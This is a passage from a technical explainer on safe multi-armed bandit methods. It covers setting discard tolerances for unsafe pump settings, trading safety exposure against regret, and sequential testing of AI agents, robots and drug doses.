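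This version has no tolerance and no slack. It never rules out a safe pair when the signal is correct, because only real damage can start the chain of updates, but it is as fragile as the first-damage rule when there are false alarms. If the robot's episodes had averaged 50 steps, it would have tried each pair about 3,500 times. A sensor with one false alarm per 1,000 steps would then have raised at least one on about 97% of the safe pairs, and the errors would also have spread backwards to other pairs.

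Castellano and colleagues give the learner a budget of k damage events per trajectory in one extension. They add the remaining budget to the state and count only an event that exceeds the budget as damage, which reduces the problem to the version that allows no damage. But this budget is a fixed number of events, not a rate like the bandit's 10%. A pump that trips in 2% of runs will exceed any fixed budget if it runs long enough, so the barrier learner would eventually rule it out, while the bandit test would protect it.

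## Choosing the settings inside a learning system

A designer who can assign numerical penalties to unsafe pulls and to wrongly discarded safe arms can calculate the tolerance α instead of using a customary value such as 0.05.

### The tolerance with the lowest total cost

Let c be the cost of one pull of an unsafe arm and L the cost of losing one safe arm. If all M unsafe arms are exactly at the limit, the learner needs about M log(1/α)/kl(μ, μ − ε) pulls to discard them, ignoring overshoot. It also loses up to (K − M)α safe arms on average. The total cost is therefore about

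cM log(1/α)/kl(μ, μ − ε) + L(K − M)α.

Each halving of α adds the same amount of exposure but prevents only half as many losses as the halving before it. Setting the derivative to zero gives the tolerance with the lowest total cost,

α = cM/(L(K − M) kl(μ, μ − ε)),

or α = 1 if the formula gives a larger number.

Suppose a plant has 100 pump settings, 10 of them unsafe, and losing a safe setting is as bad as 1,000 unsafe runs. With c = 1, L = 1,000 and the usual limit and slack, the best tolerance α is about 0.0054. A setting at the limit is then discarded after an average of about 253 pulls if we ignore overshoot, and at most 287 if we include it. Our bound on the overshoot is the same for every α, so it doesn't affect the choice of α.

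The expected cost is 3,014, of which 2,530 comes from unsafe runs and 484 from lost settings. At the best tolerance, the cost of lost settings is cM/kl, whatever L is. A plant that values its safe settings more will lose fewer of them and accept more unsafe runs, but the total value of the settings it loses stays the same.

The exact value of the tolerance α matters little near the optimum. Using x times the best tolerance adds (cM/kl)(x − 1 − log x) to the cost. Doubling the best tolerance raises the total cost by 5%, and halving it raises the total by 3%. With larger errors, it is much better to be too strict than too lenient. A tolerance ten times too small adds about 23%, while one ten times too large more than doubles the cost.

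The formula assumes the worst case for every arm, with the unsafe arms at 10% damage and the safe ones at 5%. If the safe arms were spread evenly between 0 and 5% and the unsafe ones between 10% and 20%, the best tolerance would be roughly 0.02, because most of the safe arms would rarely be discarded anyway. The designer should leave arms between 5% and 10% out of K − M, because the guarantee doesn't cover them.

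### When the number of unsafe arms is a guess

The designer usually has to guess M. The table shows the effect of a wrong guess when 10 of the 100 settings are unsafe.

| Assumed number of unsafe settings | Tolerance α | Pulls of a setting at the limit | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 369 | 3,735 |
| 5 | 0.0025 | 289 | 3,121 |
| 10 | 0.0054 | 253 | 3,014 |
| 20 | 0.0121 | 214 | 3,227 |
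| 50 | 0.0484 | 147 | 5,824 |

Guessing one tenth of the true number raises the cost by 24%, while guessing five times the true number nearly doubles it. A designer with no better information should therefore guess low.

If the designer has a probability for each possible M, only the average M is needed to set the tolerance, because the total cost is linear in M. A designer who considers 2 and 50 unsafe settings equally likely should plan for 26, which gives a tolerance of about 0.017. With 96 or more unsafe settings, the formula reaches its cap of 1. Testing would then add more to the total cost than keeping the few safe settings would save, so the best plan is to abandon all 100 settings without testing them.

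If the learner revises its guess during the run, which it can do, the false-discard guarantee holds for the largest tolerance it might use, not its current one.

### Wrapping the rule around a reward learner

The discard rule doesn't use rewards, so it can run alongside any reward-maximizing algorithm. In each round, that algorithm chooses an arm that the rule hasn't discarded, and the pull updates both the algorithm's reward estimates and the arm's evidence score.

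The false-discard guarantee and the bound on exposure hold for every reward algorithm, but the algorithm may never find all the unsafe arms. If it settles on one productive setting and stops trying the others, an unsafe setting with low throughput can stay in the set for years. The unsafe setting does no harm as long as the pump doesn't use it. But if the productive setting's throughput falls, or the learner discards it, the algorithm will turn to settings that nobody has tested properly.

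Castellano and colleagues avoid this by requiring a minimum share of pulls for every remaining arm. If this requirement never ends, it reduces reward in every round. For example, if 10% of runs go to random settings, which deliver 0.2 less reward per run than the best setting, the plant loses 2,000 units of reward every 100,000 runs.

The learner can end this forced exploration of an arm once the arm's evidence score is low enough to clear it as safe. With 100 arms and at most a 5% chance of ever clearing an unsafe one, the score must fall to −log(100/0.05), or −7.6. An arm at 5% damage takes about 455 pulls on average to reach that score, and one at 2% takes about 194. The reward algorithm may then pull the arm any number of times or not at all, and each pull continues the safety test.

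In *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022) combine safety and reward in a single rule. For each arm, the learner calculates a lower confidence bound on its risk and an upper confidence bound on its reward. It then pulls the arm with the highest upper reward bound among those whose lower risk bound is within the limit.

This rule excludes arms only temporarily. The confidence bounds widen slowly as the number of rounds grows, so an arm that the learner has not pulled for a long time eventually looks plausibly safe again. This lets the best safe arm return after an unlucky start, but it also lets unsafe arms return, and the number of unsafe pulls grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds T.

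The theorem bounds the pulls of each unsafe arm at roughly log T divided by the larger of two divergences. One measures how far the arm's risk is above the limit, and the other how far its reward is below that of the best safe arm. Over 100,000 rounds, the risk divergence alone gives a bound of about 259 pulls for a setting that trips in 20% of runs. For a setting that trips in 11%, the bound is about 21,000, because this method has no slack. But if the 11% setting earns a reward of 1 in half of its runs and the best safe setting does so in 70%, the reward divergence lowers the bound to about 132 pulls.

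### Does exposure stay constant while regret grows?

Castellano and colleagues contrast bounded exposure with unbounded regret, but a learner that wants both safety and reward loses much of this advantage.

Suppose the best safe setting delivers Δ more reward per run than the next best. If the best setting is protected, the learner discards it with probability at most α. If the learner does discard it, it loses Δ in reward on every remaining run. The expected loss over n runs is therefore at most αΔn, ignoring the small chance that the learner also discards the next best setting. With a fixed α, this bound grows in proportion to n, much faster than the logarithmic regret of an ordinary bandit learner.

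Choosing α = 1/n caps the expected loss at Δ for a run of any length, but the exposure then grows with log n. The table gives values calculated for n = 100,000, Δ = 0.1 and 10 unsafe settings at the limit, ignoring overshoot.

| Tolerance α | Pulls per unsafe setting | Total exposure | Expected reward lost, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 111 | 1,115 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 223 | 2,230 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 334 | 3,344 | 10 |
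| 0.00001 (1/n) | 557 | 5,574 | 0.1 |

With α = 1/n, a million runs would add another 111 pulls per unsafe setting, and exposure would grow at the same logarithmic rate as regret.

A tolerance of 1/n rarely minimizes the expected cost. Replacing L(K − M) with Δn in the cost formula accounts for the lost reward and gives a best tolerance of cM/(Δn kl). If an unsafe run is weighted the same as one unit of lost reward, the best tolerance for 100,000 runs is 0.048, and the expected cost is 1,950, compared with 5,574 at α = 1/n. But the best tolerance still shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the exposure again grows with log n.

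Chen and colleagues also find that regret grows logarithmically. They define the regret of each pull as the reward it gives up or the amount by which its risk exceeds the limit, whichever is larger, and prove a lower bound that matches their upper bound for long runs. If an unsafe arm offers more reward than the best safe one, a learner has to keep checking whether that arm is unsafe, because discarding it would lose reward in every later round if it were safe.

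Knowing the damage limit still helps the learner. *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2013) shows that regret can stay bounded if the learner knows the best arm's average reward and a lower bound on the gap to the other arms, but not if it knows only the gap. In the safety problem, the damage limit and the slack provide similar information. *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015) shows that regret is logarithmic when the learner looks for the best arm, but can stay bounded when any arm above a given threshold will do.

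The same is true of safety. Suppose at least one arm is protected, the arms are independent, and the learner always pulls the arm with the lowest evidence score. This learner needs no tolerance because it never discards an arm. After n pulls of an unsafe arm, it pulls that arm again only if the arm's score is no higher than the protected arm's. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the protected arm's score ever reaches s is at most e^(−s). The probability of another unsafe pull is therefore at most the expected value of min(1, 1/L), where L is the unsafe arm's likelihood ratio after n pulls. This expected value is at most ρⁿ, where ρ is the overlap measure from the survival bound. Summing over n shows that the expected number of pulls of each unsafe arm is at most 1/(1 − ρ), however long the run lasts. In the running example, ρ is 0.99537 and the bound is 216 pulls.

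With this rule, the learner can find *a* safe arm with bounded exposure and no risk of discarding one. But the rule ignores reward, so it may settle on a setting that hardly moves any water. Finding the best safe arm and keeping it is harder. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) makes a similar point about learners that test the arms, choose one and then stick with it. Any chance of a wrong choice, however small, makes their regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

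### The choices in order

Some settings depend on others, so the designer should choose the limit and slack first, then decide whether discarded arms can return and which errors matter across the whole set, and only then calculate the tolerance. The designer should choose the sampling rule last. Suppose the plant with 100 settings, about 10 of them probably unsafe, makes 1,000 runs a day.

The limit depends on how much damage the plant can tolerate, and the designer must decide whether to apply it to each setting or to the average over all runs. Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a harmless arm that earns 0.5 per pull and an arm that earns 1 but always causes damage. With a 10% limit on the average, the best plan pulls the damaging arm in a tenth of all rounds. In the plant, that plan would regularly use a setting that is certain to cause a trip, so the operator applies the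 10% limit to each setting separately.

The slack determines which acceptable settings the plant loses. With a slack of 0.05, the learner eventually discards every setting above 7.24%. The operator accepts this loss because they expect few useful settings between 7% and 10%. If the most productive settings were in that range, a smaller slack would be worth the much longer detection times.

Re-admitting discarded settings can lower L, the loss from discarding a safe setting. If an engineer can inspect and restore a discarded setting at a loss equivalent to 100 unsafe runs, L is 100 instead of 1,000. The best tolerance is then 0.054, and a setting at the limit lasts 141 pulls instead of 253. This plant has no such inspection, so discards are permanent and L stays at 1,000.

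The safe settings are largely interchangeable, so the operator sets a tolerance for each one separately, without a correction for their number.

The cost formula gives 0.0054, which the operator rounds to 0.005. The learner discards a setting once its record is at least 200 times as probable at 10% damage as at 5%. It can do so at the eighth trip if that trip comes within the setting's first 12 runs, at the ninth within 26 or at the tenth within 40. A setting at the limit lasts 257 to 290 runs on average, so the 10 unsafe settings account for at most 2,900 runs on average. The plant loses at most 0.45 of its 90 safe settings on average. Once the learner has discarded all the unsafe settings, the expected share of discards that were mistaken is at most 4.3%.

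The operator first samples the settings round-robin and stops testing a setting once the learner has discarded it or its score has fallen to −7.6. If all 90 safe settings trip in 5% of runs, testing takes about 44,000 runs, or 44 days. At 2% it takes about 20 days. Each setting with a trip rate near 7% adds roughly 1,100 runs, because its score has almost no trend. The reward algorithm then chooses among the remaining settings, and the safety test stays on. The operator could instead start the reward algorithm on day one and reserve 10% of the runs for testing. That would protect production in the early weeks but make testing take up to ten times as long.

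Retesting the discarded settings would not be worthwhile. It would recover at most 0.45 safe settings on average, worth 450, but would cause at least 2,565 more unsafe runs if the unsafe settings are at the limit. Retesting makes sense only if something has changed, for example after a repair.

### Sequential tests on AI agents and robots

AI developers face the same choices when they test software whose behavior varies between runs. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies Wald's two-sided test to AI agents, programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks. The test checks whether a change to an agent's prompt, model or tools has made the agent less reliable.

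A fixed-size test needs about 100 runs per scenario to detect a 10-point fall in the pass rate with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 10% miss rate. Bhardwaj estimates that one complete check of 50 scenarios costs $25,000 to $75,000, at $5 to $15 per run. By Wald's formulas, a sequential test needs an average of about 54 runs per scenario to detect a fall from 90% to 80%, which is close to the halving Bhardwaj expects.

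The experiments covered five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and three scenarios: e-commerce, customer support and code generation. The 7,605 runs cost $227, or about three cents each, so these tasks were much cheaper than the ones in the price estimate. Bhardwaj reports that the sequential test needed 78% fewer runs in every scenario, which would leave about 22 of every 100. With the error rates above, Wald's test clears an agent after 20 passes in a row, so a saving this large would fit agents that almost never failed. Agents closer to the required pass rate would need more runs.

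The same experiments also show that a sequential test's performance depends on its failure signal. Bhardwaj reports that pass/fail testing detected none of the behavioural changes in one comparison, while a test on "behavioral fingerprints" detected 86% of them. A fingerprint is a short list of numbers that describes how the agent worked, such as which tools it used. Pass/fail testing can miss changes because an agent can change its behaviour considerably and still pass.

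*Many Steps into One* (2026) applies a one-sided test to agents that save effort by replacing several reasoning steps with a stored shortcut. The agent adopts a shortcut once there is enough evidence that it is reliable, so the null hypothesis is that the shortcut is not reliable enough, the opposite of the null hypothesis in the Relaxed Inspector. One version of the test sets its two tested rates using an estimate of the agent's normal accuracy from data, which breaks the error guarantee. When that estimate came from at most 20 labelled examples, the agent wrongly adopted shortcuts slightly below the required accuracy with a probability between 10% and 40%.

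In a larger comparison, the version with estimated rates adopted bad shortcuts in 477 of 147,349 encounters (0.32%), and a betting test did so in 33 of 190,187 (0.017%). Simple counting rules adopted all the bad shortcuts. A plant would run into the same problem if it estimated its damage limit from a few runs of an existing setting and treated the estimate as exact.

Robotics researchers use sequential tests to compare control policies, the programs that decide how a robot moves, and often want to stop as soon as one policy is clearly better. In simulations with up to 500 trials and a 5% error limit, *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) shows that repeated use of Barnard's test, a standard fixed-size method, pushes the error rate above the limit, while tests designed for continuous checking stay within it. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) finds that sequential tests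 usually reach a decision well before the 1,000 trials of its fixed-size comparison. They can stop even earlier if the robot gets partial credit for an unfinished task, because each trial then provides more information than success or failure alone. For rankings of several policies, *AnyRank* (2026) moves the permitted error between comparisons as the evaluation proceeds, which wastes less of it than a Bonferroni correction.

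### When a single damage event is too many

If one damage event could destroy the plant or kill a patient, the discard rule is unsuitable even with a limit of zero, because it discards an arm only after that arm has caused damage. The learner needs prior knowledge to avoid unsafe arms from the start.

Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021), in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, show what knowledge is enough to find the most effective of several drugs when the highest safe dose of each is unknown. The experimenter knows one safe starting dose for each drug, and knows that benefit and side effects rise in proportion to the dose. Each trial gives a noisy measurement of both.

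In each stage, the algorithm gives each drug at the highest dose it has verified as safe, estimates how strongly side effects rise with the dose, and adds a margin for error. It then calculates the highest dose that would be within the limit even with that margin. Each stage halves the measurement error, so it needs about four times as many trials as the one before.

Suppose the starting dose is 1, side effects rise by 0.1 per unit of dose, and the limit is 0.5, so the highest safe dose is 5. If every estimate were exact, the verified dose would stay at 1 after the first stage and then rise to 1.43, 2.67, 4.05 and 4.64, getting close to 5 without exceeding it. The algorithm drops a drug once that drug's best possible safe effect is below what another drug has already been shown to achieve.

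With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm gives only safe doses and finds the best drug. This safety requires extra trials. The lower bound on the number needed to rule out an inferior drug is 1 + r² + s² times the bound in the standard problem, where r and s are the ratios of benefit to side effect for the best drug and the inferior one. If both ratios are 2, the factor is 9. The algorithm matches this bound apart from constants, logarithmic factors and smaller terms.

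An individual patient may still react badly under this method, because a dose counts as safe if its average side effect is within the limit. The method also needs a graded measurement that gives warning before the limit is reached. The pump's relay shows only whether a trip occurred, and the engineer can learn nothing about one setting from a clean run at another without knowing how the two are related. If the settings differed only in speed and the plant measured motor temperature, the operator could raise the speed in small steps in the same way, but this is not possible with 100 unrelated settings.

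Wang and colleagues also cover drugs whose effects rise with the dose in an unknown way that may not be proportional. The experimenter must then know the fastest rate at which side effects can rise. The algorithm must also be allowed to exceed the limit by a small chosen amount, because the experimenter can't learn from doses within the limit how well a drug would work exactly at the limit.

Safety constraints can apply to the actions tried while learning or only to the final recommendation, as *Pure Exploration Beyond Reward Feedback* (2025) points out. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) constrains only the recommendation. This approach suits a plant that can test its settings in an accurate simulator, where trips do no harm.

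The BESIDE algorithm rejects each arm as either unsafe or low in reward, whichever is easier to prove. In one example, an arm has almost the highest reward but is far above the risk limit, so the algorithm rejects it as unsafe. Another arm is barely above the limit but earns very little, so the algorithm rejects it for its low reward without determining whether it is safe. In a simulator, the operator can skip checking the safety of every setting that is clearly too unproductive to use.
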